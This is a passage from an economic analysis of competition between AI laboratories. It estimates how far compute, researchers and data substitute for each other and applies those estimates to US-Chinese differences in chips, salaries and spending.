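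An observer can't identify the bottleneck from a laboratory's budget, because spending shares no longer match input shares when compute is fixed. A laboratory with 1.5 units of compute, 7.5 of researchers and 2.5 of data, each priced at 1 per unit, spends 13 per cent of its budget on compute, but at σ = 0.5 compute's input share is 94 per cent. A modeller who used the spending share as the input share would greatly underestimate the importance of compute.

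Idle resources are a clearer sign, but they appear only when the inputs are close to perfect complements. With a Leontief function, staff without chips for their experiments have nothing to do. At σ = 0.5, they would still find something slightly useful to do, such as checking code or planning the next experiment more carefully, so they would not appear idle. Idle chips can also mislead. They may sit unused because somebody has to look at one result before starting the next experiment, which could mean that there are too few people or just that each experiment depends on the last.

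A queue for compute is weaker evidence that compute is the bottleneck than it seems. If a laboratory doesn't charge its teams for compute, they will ask for more as long as it is of any use to them, so there will be a queue even when chips are plentiful. The length of the queue matters less than what the laboratory would learn from the experiments at the back of it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper, treats compute for experiments, for running AI systems and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside labour and data. A laboratory can usually move chips between these uses, so a long queue of experiments waiting for chips during a large training run may only reflect how managers divided the chips. If chips are short overall, an extra chip should be worth about the same in each use.

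A laboratory could learn more by giving some teams 10 per cent more chips and others 10 per cent more people, then comparing how much faster they worked. At σ = 0.5 and a tenth of the base compute, the extra chips would raise composite effort by about 9 per cent and the extra people by 0.4 per cent. This trial would measure input shares at the current mix, but to estimate σ the laboratory would have to repeat it at a different mix and see how the shares changed. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ, though it is much harder to measure how much faster a team has learned than to count its chips.

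## Estimating how far compute and researchers replace each other

Until someone runs such trials, estimates have to come from what laboratories have bought and the prices they paid. One year's budget is enough to estimate the input shares, but estimating σ requires budgets from several years with different prices, because σ describes how the mix of inputs responds to price changes.

### Reading the shares from a budget

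The cheapest split of a budget matches the input shares, so a modeller can treat an observed 60 per cent of spending on compute as an input share of 0.6.

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an input's share of a laboratory's spending equals the elasticity of effort with respect to that input. This holds for any function with constant returns to scale, provided the laboratory minimises its costs. A modeller needs to assume Cobb-Douglas only to apply the same share to a different mix of inputs. If the laboratory doesn't minimise its costs, its budget still shows what it believes each input is worth.

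The usual figures for this calculation are OpenAI's for 2024, about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share of the total is 0.59. Economists who use these figures credit The Information, a technology news site. The likely source is its October article by Weinberg (2024), *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, The Information analysed data from OpenAI's financial documents. Epoch AI traces the compute figures to documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year is a projection. It warns against treating them as completely reliable. The salary figure probably comes from the same documents, but that is less certain.

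The 0.59 also depends on which costs the modeller compares. The $1 billion covers only one year of OpenAI's research compute and leaves out the $3 billion for training. As a partial check, OpenAI's audited accounts put all its R&D spending in 2024 at $7.81 billion, according to the Where's Your Ed At newsletter report *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*.

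| Compute cost in 2024 | Compared with | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute as reported, $1.0bn | Salaries, $0.7bn | 59% |
| Research compute if spread over two years, $2.0bn | Salaries, $0.7bn | 74% |
| Research and training compute, $5.0bn | Salaries, $0.7bn | 88% |
| Research and training compute, $5.0bn | All other R&D spending, $2.8bn | 64% |

The 88 per cent figure is probably too high, because salaries normally exclude stock. The 64 per cent figure treats everything that isn't compute as the cost of researchers, although some of it must be the cost of data. That figure falls to 51 per cent if the accounts include only the $1 billion portion of research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models.

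A reasonable central value for compute's share is 0.6, but anything from 0.5 to nearly 0.9 is defensible. Under Cobb-Douglas, a laboratory in the running example that loses half its compute wins 41 per cent of the time if compute's share is 0.5 and 35 per cent if it is 0.88. The two-input estimates also leave out data. If data has a share of 0.1, compute's share falls from 0.59 to 0.53 and researchers' share falls from 0.41 to 0.37.

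### Reading σ from changes in prices

Let w be the price of a researcher and r the price of a unit of compute. (This r is a rental price, not the decisiveness of the contest.) A laboratory that minimises its costs with a CES function chooses research compute K and researchers H so that

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + a constant

If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, the laboratory uses four times as much compute per researcher at σ = 2, twice as much at σ = 1 and 1.4 times as much at σ = 0.5. The ratio of compute spending to researcher spending is proportional to (w/r)^(σ−1). So when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, its share of the budget grows if the two are substitutes (σ > 1), shrinks if they are complements (σ < 1) and stays the same under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1).

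Whitfill and Wu estimated this equation from data they had assembled through 2024 on four laboratories: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They gave each laboratory its own constant so that permanent differences between laboratories would not be mistaken for responses to prices. They assumed that AI systems did no research before 2025. Their tables report 27 observations, one per laboratory per year, although the years they list add up to 25.

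They found σ = 2.58. At that value, a laboratory would use six times as much compute per researcher when the relative price doubled.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the input from compute to experiments near the size of the largest models. The number a laboratory can run is x · K/T, as in their earlier formula, with T standing for training compute, so one experiment costs r · T/x. Putting this price and quantity into the CES rule gives

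ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + a constant

With training compute in the equation, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10.

### Why the two estimates differ

Both versions start from the same history, in which laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, but they measure its price differently. One uses the price of a given amount of computation, which fell steeply relative to wages. The other uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment, which rose because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell.

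An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of price can change the estimate of σ. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of computation halves, the largest training run grows tenfold, and a laboratory doubles its spending on compute relative to researchers. If we use the price of a unit of computation, the shift in spending implies σ = 2. If we use the price of a frontier experiment, which has risen fivefold because the experiment uses ten times the computation at half the price, the same shift implies σ = 0.57.

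A negative σ is impossible in the model because it would mean that a laboratory uses more of an input when its relative price rises. In the CES formula, the estimate of σ = −0.10 makes the exponent ρ equal to 11. With any ρ above 1, mixing compute and researchers costs more than using only one of them, so a laboratory minimising its costs would never use both. Whitfill and Wu therefore interpret the estimate as zero plus statistical error. Their standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 when they include their uncertainty about the data. With the larger error, σ could be as high as 0.7.

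Controlling for training compute creates a further problem, because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute. The left side of the equation is then ln T − ln H plus a constant, and ln T also appears on the right. With T held fixed, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows that laboratories with the same training compute didn't employ noticeably fewer people when researchers were relatively expensive. It contains no information about how many experiments they ran, because research compute is assumed to be the same share of training compute every year.

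This weakens an argument that Whitfill and Wu give for the experiments version. They reason that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate. But adding a variable that is also part of what the equation explains tends to pull the other coefficient towards zero, and can push it below zero if headcount grew while chips got cheaper, as happened. The estimate could therefore have collapsed even if raw compute were the right input. The experiments version explains 98 per cent of the variation partly because the same variable appears on both sides of the equation.

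### How well the data hold up

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on different samples and with different methods. The standard errors, in brackets in the table, include uncertainty about the data in every row but the last.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
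| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the frontier-experiment column. In the raw-compute column, however, changing how they calculated compute prices lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. Neither that estimate nor the one for 2020 onwards is statistically distinguishable from 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. The claim that compute and researchers are strong substitutes therefore depends heavily on how they measured prices and on data from years when AI laboratories were small.

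The last row addresses the problem that prices depend partly on how laboratories do research. If a new method makes researchers more productive, laboratories may bid up wages and give each researcher more chips at the same time. That would look like substitution even if there were none. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price change that they could predict from the general pay of skilled workers near each laboratory. The results hardly changed. In the frontier-experiment version, however, this prediction is slightly weaker than statisticians usually want, with an F-statistic of 9.9 rather than at least 10. Using local wages also doesn't correct errors in the compute figures.

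The one-third assumption is far from the actual level, since OpenAI's other R&D compute in 2024 cost many times as much as its final training runs. In the raw-compute version, a constant proportional error doesn't affect the estimate because the constant term absorbs it, but an error that changes over time does. If research compute doubled relative to training compute while w/r rose tenfold, the raw estimate would be too low by ln 2/ln 10, or about 0.3.

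The ratio of final training compute to total R&D compute changes over time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. Using total headcount to measure researchers causes the same kind of error. If the fraction of staff who do research halved over that period, researchers became scarcer relative to compute than the headcounts imply, and the estimate of σ would again be about 0.3 too low.

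Correcting for better algorithms moves the estimate the other way. If they let a laboratory do more research with each chip, the price of useful compute fell faster than the rental price of chips, and the raw estimate attributes too much of the change to substitution. If algorithms improved as fast as w/r rose, the amount by which σ exceeds 1 should be halved, which lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 1.79. This correction moves σ towards 1 but never past it, however fast algorithms improve.

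OpenAI's later accounts provide a rough check that doesn't use Whitfill and Wu's data. At σ = 2.58, each doubling of w/r triples the ratio of compute spending to researcher spending, which would raise compute's share from 59 to 81 per cent. OpenAI's R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, according to TechSpot. People familiar with the matter confirmed the 2025 figures to the Financial Times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). If the Microsoft payments were all for compute, compute made up 55 per cent of R&D spending in 2025, compared with 64 per cent for 2024 in the table above. That 55 per cent leaves out payments to other cloud companies, and stock awards may have inflated the 2025 R&D total. Still, these figures don't suggest that compute's share was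 rising as fast as σ = 2.58 would require.

### The dispute over extrapolation

These estimates are best known for their use in the debate over whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. The answer matters for a contest because it determines whether a laboratory with a large AI workforce can overtake a rival with more compute.

In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argued that compute would stop such a speed-up early. It cited a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. At that value the inputs are only mildly complementary, but a CES function that weights them equally still caps progress at five or six times today's speed. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Its strongest point is that mild complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy,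 so anyone who expects AI research to be an exception should explain why.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, says this is because an AI laboratory can test ideas at a small scale, whereas a washing-machine factory can't test them on washing machines a thousandth of the normal size. With enough skilled labour, the laboratory could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the unpromising ones early. Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, based on his judgement of how fast progress could possibly go. After thinking the options through and talking to AI researchers, he considers any maximum below ten times today's speed implausible, but he concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower one.

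Davidson also objects that economists' estimates are about having more workers, while AI may provide better ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. If that gain comes only through labour, and the inputs have equal weights, σ must be above 0.72, because at lower values no improvement in labour can produce a sixfold speed-up. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but unlike the manufacturing estimate they are about AI research.

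The frontier-experiment version is the strongest reply to Davidson, because small experiments are little use if ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. He answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has been falling for a decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also imply a decline. The largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the number of frontier-sized runs the chips could carry out falls by roughly a fifth to a third each year. If σ were zero and experiments were the scarce input, progress should have slowed. Whitfill and Wu's regression couldn't detect this, because the number of experiments is fixed in their data.

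But laboratories may have been getting better at learning from small runs, which would have hidden the bottleneck without removing it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites evidence that scale matters. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text) improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. An appendix to the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers were paying for large runs. A laboratory that was short of chips for years might find methods suited to small runs.

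That resembles Chad Jones's hypothesis that σ rises as people reorganise production. The hypothesis is supported by the fact that Cobb-Douglas, in which σ equals 1, describes long-run economic growth well, even though yearly data usually give a σ below 1. For AI research, Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI workers could do the reorganising in days or weeks, but his argument assumes the workers whose effect is in dispute. For a contest that lasts one model generation, between laboratories staffed mostly by people, the relevant σ is the short-run one, which is probably lower than any value that applies over a decade.

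### What newer work adds

In September 2026, it was still unclear how far compute and researchers can replace each other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their 2025 findings on substitution "inconclusive". In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck. They considered the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their model.

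The 2026 paper avoids σ by estimating how much each gain in AI capability must raise research effort for progress to sustain itself. It measures capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. It estimates that one more point on the index takes about 15 per cent more effective compute, and that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year. At those rates, 15 per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, so if each new point made researchers 15 per cent more productive, they could reach the next point without extra chips or people.

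The economists' rough figure for the current gain is 9 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since the company released its coding agent. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour's weight is a third and compute stays fixed, a fourfold rise in labour increases research effort by 3.7 per cent per point at σ = 2, 2.9 per cent under Cobb-Douglas and 1.8 per cent at σ = 0.5. The value of σ changes the result by a factor of two, but all three results are well below 15 per cent.

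One of the few direct measurements in the paper comes from a METR study of AI agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, including the cost of both the AI and its experiments. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. This suggests that agents can't yet replace researchers once the easy ideas are gone. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and training NanoGPT is a much smaller task than training a frontier model.

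The economists also favour randomised trials inside laboratories. They admit these would be expensive, and suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask a laboratory's managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

Those three answers would be enough to tell whether σ is above or below 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, the gain from doubling both inputs equals the product of the two separate gains. If compute's weight is two thirds, doubling researchers multiplies effort by 1.26 and doubling compute multiplies it by 1.59, for a product of 2. Doubling both inputs also doubles effort at other values of σ, but the product of the separate gains changes. At σ = 0.5 the gains are 1.20 and 1.50, with a product of 1.8. At σ = 2 they are 1.30 and 1.63, with a product of 2.1. The comparison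 still works under crowding if crowding raises all three gains to the same power below 1.

Managers' guesses aren't accurate enough to tell 1.8 from 2.1. Asking about ten times as much of each input would separate the cases more clearly, because the product is then 3.6 at σ = 0.5, 10 under Cobb-Douglas and 18 at σ = 2. However, nobody has managed a laboratory through a change that large, so the answers would be less reliable.

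### Running the contest at both values

A modeller using these estimates should take the input shares from budgets and run the contest twice, once with σ = 2.58 and once with σ = 0, the nearest possible value to −0.10. The table gives both results for the running example, with r = 1 and input shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at the base point. It applies the same σ to data, for which there is no estimate.

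| One laboratory's situation, with its rival at the base point | σ = 2.58 | Cobb-Douglas | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if it loses half its compute | 40.6% | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| Chance if it loses nine tenths of its compute | 27.2% | 20.1% | 9.1% |
| Chance if it loses nine tenths but has ten times the researchers and data | 72.0% | 38.7% | 9.1% |
| Chance if it pays double for compute and both choose their budgets freely | 42.0% | 39.8% | 38.5% |
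| Compute's part of its budget at double the price | 33% | 60% | 75% |

The two estimates of σ give effects of a higher price on the odds that differ by less than four percentage points, so the dispute over σ hardly matters there. They give opposite answers, however, on whether a laboratory could make up for a severe shortage of chips by hiring. On that question, the modeller should report both results and not average the two values of σ, because the average, 1.24, would give the laboratory short of chips a 51 per cent chance of winning, which neither estimate supports.

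The run with σ = 0 also needs a different compute input. The estimate behind it concerns frontier-scale experiments, so the modeller should divide each laboratory's research compute by the size of the largest training run in the industry. If the largest training run grows tenfold while a laboratory's resources stay the same, that laboratory can do only a tenth as many experiments, and its composite effort falls by nine tenths.

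## Deciding which input to race in when rivals pay different prices

A laboratory can also decide where to move its money after a price changes by using the rule that the last dollar on each input should add the same amount of composite effort. It divides each input's share by what it already spends on that input to get the percentage by which one more unit of money raises effort. At the base point of the running example, this is 4 per cent for compute, researchers and data, since 0.6/15, 0.3/7.5 and 0.1/2.5 are all 0.04.

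Suppose compute now costs rival 2 twice as much, but at first it keeps spending 15 on compute, 7.5 on researchers and 2.5 on data, so it gets half as much compute as before. The second and third columns of the table show how much one more unit of money would add to its effort before it changes its spending. The last three columns describe rival 2 after it has moved money between inputs until the gains are equal again.

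| Function | Gain from one more unit of money on compute | Gain from one more on researchers or data | Compute's part of the new budget | Compute, relative to rival 1's | Researchers, relative to rival 1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 2 | 3.4% | 4.9% | 43% | 36% | 143% |
| Cobb-Douglas | 4.0% | 4.0% | 60% | 50% | 100% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 68% | 57% | 80% |
| Leontief | 6.7% | 0% | 75% | 63% | 63% |

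When the inputs are substitutes, rival 2 shifts its budget from expensive compute to researchers. At σ = 2, it ends up with 43 per cent more researchers than rival 1 and about a third as much compute. When the inputs are complements, it spends a larger share of its budget on compute and employs fewer researchers than rival 1, because extra researchers would have too little compute to work with. Under Cobb-Douglas, the price difference doesn't change how it divides its budget.

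Rival 1's chance of winning is still between 59 and 62 per cent in all four cases, and choosing the wrong mix of inputs lowers rival 2's chance only slightly. At σ = 2, if rival 2 kept buying inputs in the old proportions, it would win 38.5 per cent of the time instead of 41.2.

### Why a shortage does more harm than a high price

A high enough price can reduce a laboratory's chance of winning as much as a shortage does. Under Cobb-Douglas, a laboratory that pays ten times as much as its rival for compute wins 20 per cent of the time, the same as if it could get only a tenth of its rival's compute. When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, it wins 16 per cent of the time with the tenfold price and 14 per cent with the shortage. The mix of inputs also starts to matter at a tenfold price. At σ = 2, the laboratory has a 32 per cent chance of winning with the best mix and a 14 per cent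 chance if it keeps the old proportions.

Actual price gaps between AI laboratories, as far as anyone has documented them, are much smaller than tenfold, while gaps in quantity are not. A limit on quantity also does more harm as the prize grows, whereas a price handicap does not. If the prize doubles to 200, a laboratory that pays double for compute can buy twice as much as before, but so can its rival, and its chance of winning stays at 39.8 per cent. A laboratory that cannot get more than half the base amount of compute can only add researchers and data, while its rival adds compute as well. Under Cobb-Douglas, its chance of winning falls from 40.3 to 32.1 per cent.

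### What American and Chinese laboratories pay

Chinese laboratories pay researchers less. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 for a junior researcher at DeepSeek. A laboratory's budget depends on these figures, not on the twofold gap that remains after adjusting for the cost of living, so DeepSeek can hire 1.75 to 3.5 times as many junior researchers for the same money. If the researchers' share is 0.3 and the researchers are equally good, that would offset a compute price 32 to 87 per cent above the rival's.

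Electricity is a much smaller advantage. China leads in energy infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that electricity generally costs an American AI data centre less than 10 per cent of its annual revenue, so passing on a doubled electricity bill in full would raise the price of compute by less than 10 per cent. A laboratory paying that much more for compute would still win at least 48.6 per cent of the time.

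Chips and other computing equipment account for about 80 per cent of the cost of building an AI data centre, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that this equipment costs much the same around the world. A Chinese laboratory that can buy or rent Nvidia chips legally probably doesn't pay a large premium for them, but it has difficulty getting enough.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates China's total supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI alone had about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. According to Institute for Progress figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, nearly a quarter of China's supply comes from remote access and another fifth from smuggling, so almost half of it depends on how well the United States enforces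 its chip controls.

Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Feith, who advocates export controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output this year will be 1 to 2 per cent of American output. The estimates differ by a factor of two or more, but this hardly affects the conclusion.

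The shortage of chips also wastes China's advantage in power. Chips and electricity are close to perfect complements in producing compute, since neither produces any without the other. One of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, offers around 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American one, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. More electricity would not change that. American companies are closer to the opposite position, because many wait years for a grid connection. However, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes them as short of chips as well.

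American and Chinese companies differ as much in spending as they do in chips. Capital Group, an investment company, estimated that capital spending by the major American technology companies would rise from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026, and that of their Chinese counterparts from $57 billion to $118 billion, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The American total would fall only from about 7.5 to 6.7 times the Chinese total. In a Cobb-Douglas contest, two sides that valued the prize equally and could buy whatever they liked would spend the same amount, even at different prices, so at least one of those conditions must fail.

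Chinese companies may spend less because they expect less from winning, since a rival that values the prize at a seventh as much spends a seventh as much. They may also be unable to raise the money. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web, and the smaller Chinese laboratories make no profit and depend on each new model to bring in the next round of funding. Or there may not be enough chips to buy. Alibaba's chief executive has said that its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. All three probably contribute, and the spending totals alone can't separate them. The difference matters for the model because more money would help a laboratory short of funds but not one that can't get chips.

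### Whether talent can make up for compute

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. People who expect Chinese laboratories to keep up often point to the quality and number of their researchers. In the running example, the question is how many researchers a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would need to keep up. The middle columns of the table give it 1.75 and 3.5 times as many researchers as its rival, the multiples that DeepSeek's lower salaries could buy. Both laboratories have the same data.

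| Function | Chance with equal researchers | With 1.75 times as many | With 3.5 times as many | Researchers needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 2 | 25.8% | 32.0% | 42.0% | 5.6 times as many |
| Cobb-Douglas | 20.1% | 22.9% | 26.8% | 100 times as many |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | 13.5% | 13.8% | 13.9% | No number is enough |
| Leontief | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | No number is enough |

Cheaper researchers can make up for a shortage of compute only if they replace compute easily. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, a laboratory that paid half its rival's salaries could spend 1.5 on compute, 21 on researchers and 2.5 on data. It would then spend 25 in total, the same as its rival, and win half the time. At Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ, 2.58, the laboratory would need only 4.5 times as many researchers as its rival with the same compute. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), it would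 need a hundred times as many, and their salaries would cost several times the prize.

Chinese laboratories' budgets are weak evidence on whether they are making this trade, because they fit Cobb-Douglas about as well as they fit substitution. In 2025 MiniMax spent 3.0 times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai spent 2.5 times as much. OpenAI spent about seven times as much on R&D compute as on salaries in 2024, which makes the Chinese companies seem to lean towards people, as they would if the inputs were substitutes. But OpenAI's salary figure probably leaves out stock. If salaries were 40 per cent of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assumed, OpenAI's ratio would be 2.9 and all three companies would divide their money in nearly the same way, though that assumption is doubtful.

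Epoch AI doubts that talent favours laboratories with less compute. These laboratories have produced clever methods, and a shortage of compute pushes them towards risky ideas that save a lot of it, while a company with a very expensive training run might avoid such risks. But OpenAI and Anthropic pay more and can hire researchers away from their rivals, and some discoveries help more as training runs get larger. Epoch AI's best evidence is that Google and OpenAI developed modern language models based on the Transformer architecture, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models. Both companies had plenty of compute and talent, so it's unclear which explains this record, and Epoch AI concedes that the inventors may not have needed much compute.

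Reports from Chinese laboratories suggest that σ is low, at least in the short run. According to Hindustan Times, engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba told reporters that research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. In November 2026 DeepSeek limited the use of its chatbot to free chips for training. If engineers could easily replace chips, these companies would have made up for the shortage by hiring more of them, since China has engineers in abundance. But it is unclear from the reports how much research slowed, and engineers in any laboratory ask for more chips.

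Complementarity also affects where researchers want to work. At σ = 0.5, one more unit of researchers is worth 0.07 to a laboratory with a tenth of the base compute, compared with 1 at the base point, so a laboratory with more chips can outbid it for the same person. A Shanghai investor quoted in Hindustan Times similarly expects engineers to change jobs or leave the country if they can't get chips. So far there is little sign of this in migration. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent, though American immigration policy could explain the drop as easily as Chinese opportunities could.

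The hardest fact to explain with a compute-centred contest model is how good Chinese AI models are. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. A 39-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. In the running example, a tenfold lead in compute gives the leader an 80 per cent chance of winning. If such a lead alone explained the Arena result, the decisiveness of compute would be about 0.1, not the 0.6 used in the example.

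Part of the discrepancy arises because the Chinese model came from ByteDance, which has far more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai. With a threefold gap, the implied decisiveness would be about 0.2, which is still low. Arena also measures people's preferences between answers, which may be a weak predictor of which company wins customers with difficult work or reaches a new capability first. Probably the most important reason is that the trailing laboratory can learn from the leader through published ideas and distillation, which weakens the link between its own inputs and its results. The composite does not yet include this effect.

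Epoch AI concludes that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It thinks the gap in capabilities has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has. If so, the capability lag should grow when the compute gap does. Chinese companies had been around six months behind, according to Hindustan Times, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months as chip supplies tighten. This is one of the few forecasts in this debate that can soon be checked.

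### Choosing a race that needs less compute

A laboratory short of compute can also compete for a prize that depends less on compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers, partly because compute and capital are scarce, concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world, such as in factories. These can be modelled as separate contests with different input shares. If one of them had shares of 0.3 for compute, 0.3 for researchers and 0.4 for data, a rival with a tenth of the compute would win 33 per cent of the time under Cobb-Douglas, compared with 20 per cent in the running example.

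China's position may be strongest in data. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that using AI across China's factories generates proprietary data that improves the models, and that American chip controls are not well suited to stopping this. The argument is plausible for industrial robots. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model in which data has a share of 0.1, because a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute would need a million times its rival's data to make up for it under Cobb-Douglas, or 26 times at σ = 2.

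Companies that build applications on existing models need even less compute. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, told AFP that the new restrictions had hardly affected such firms, because very few train their own models and those that do can manage without the best chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). Whether winning these other races is worth as much as winning the main one depends on the prize. If a highly capable general model could also take over the factory work, the races would soon merge.

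### When compute also buys the researchers

A Chinese laboratory's cheaper staff help it only while people do the research. If AI systems can do a researcher's whole job, a laboratory buys research labour by running chips, so one that pays double for compute also pays double for its AI researchers.

The two rivals wouldn't switch to AI researchers at the same time. Suppose rival 2 pays twice as much for compute and half as much for human researchers. An AI researcher then becomes cheaper than a person for rival 1 first. If AI researchers get steadily cheaper, rival 2 should switch only when they cost a quarter of what they did when rival 1 switched. The table gives three stages, with rival 1's human pay set to 1, r = 1 and Cobb-Douglas shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

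| Cost to rival 1 of an AI researcher | Rival 1's cheapest research labour | Rival 2's cheapest research labour | Rival 1's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | People, at 1 | People, at 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.5 | AI, at 0.5 | People, at 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | AI, at 0.1 | AI, at 0.2 | 65% |

In the last row, the researchers' share of 0.3 has in effect moved to compute, whose share is now 0.9. If rival 2 pays twice as much for compute, rival 1's odds of winning are 2^0.9, or 1.87 to 1. Once AI researchers far outnumber people on both sides, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute wins 11 per cent of the time instead of 20.

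The result hardly depends on σ. In the last row, where AI researchers cost a tenth of what labour used to, rival 1 wins 66 per cent of the time at σ = 2 and 65 per cent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 2, it spends 81 per cent of its budget on running AI researchers and 16 per cent on experiments, because cheap labour replaces experiments. At σ = 0.5, it spends 12 per cent on AI researchers and 75 per cent on experiments, because cheap labour leaves experiments as the bottleneck. Both kinds of spending buy compute, so compute takes between 87 and 97 per cent of the budget.

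Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research than their rivals can, so the gap in capabilities could widen even if the gap in compute did not. But if AI systems can do only part of a researcher's job, a lab with capable, lower-paid staff keeps some of its advantage.

### Building first and hiring later

The inputs also differ in how long they take to arrive. A laboratory can hire a researcher in months. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, an AI data centre typically takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and about 42 in Germany. These figures exclude finding a site and the roughly one year it takes to reach full capacity. However, OpenAI got the first part of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months.

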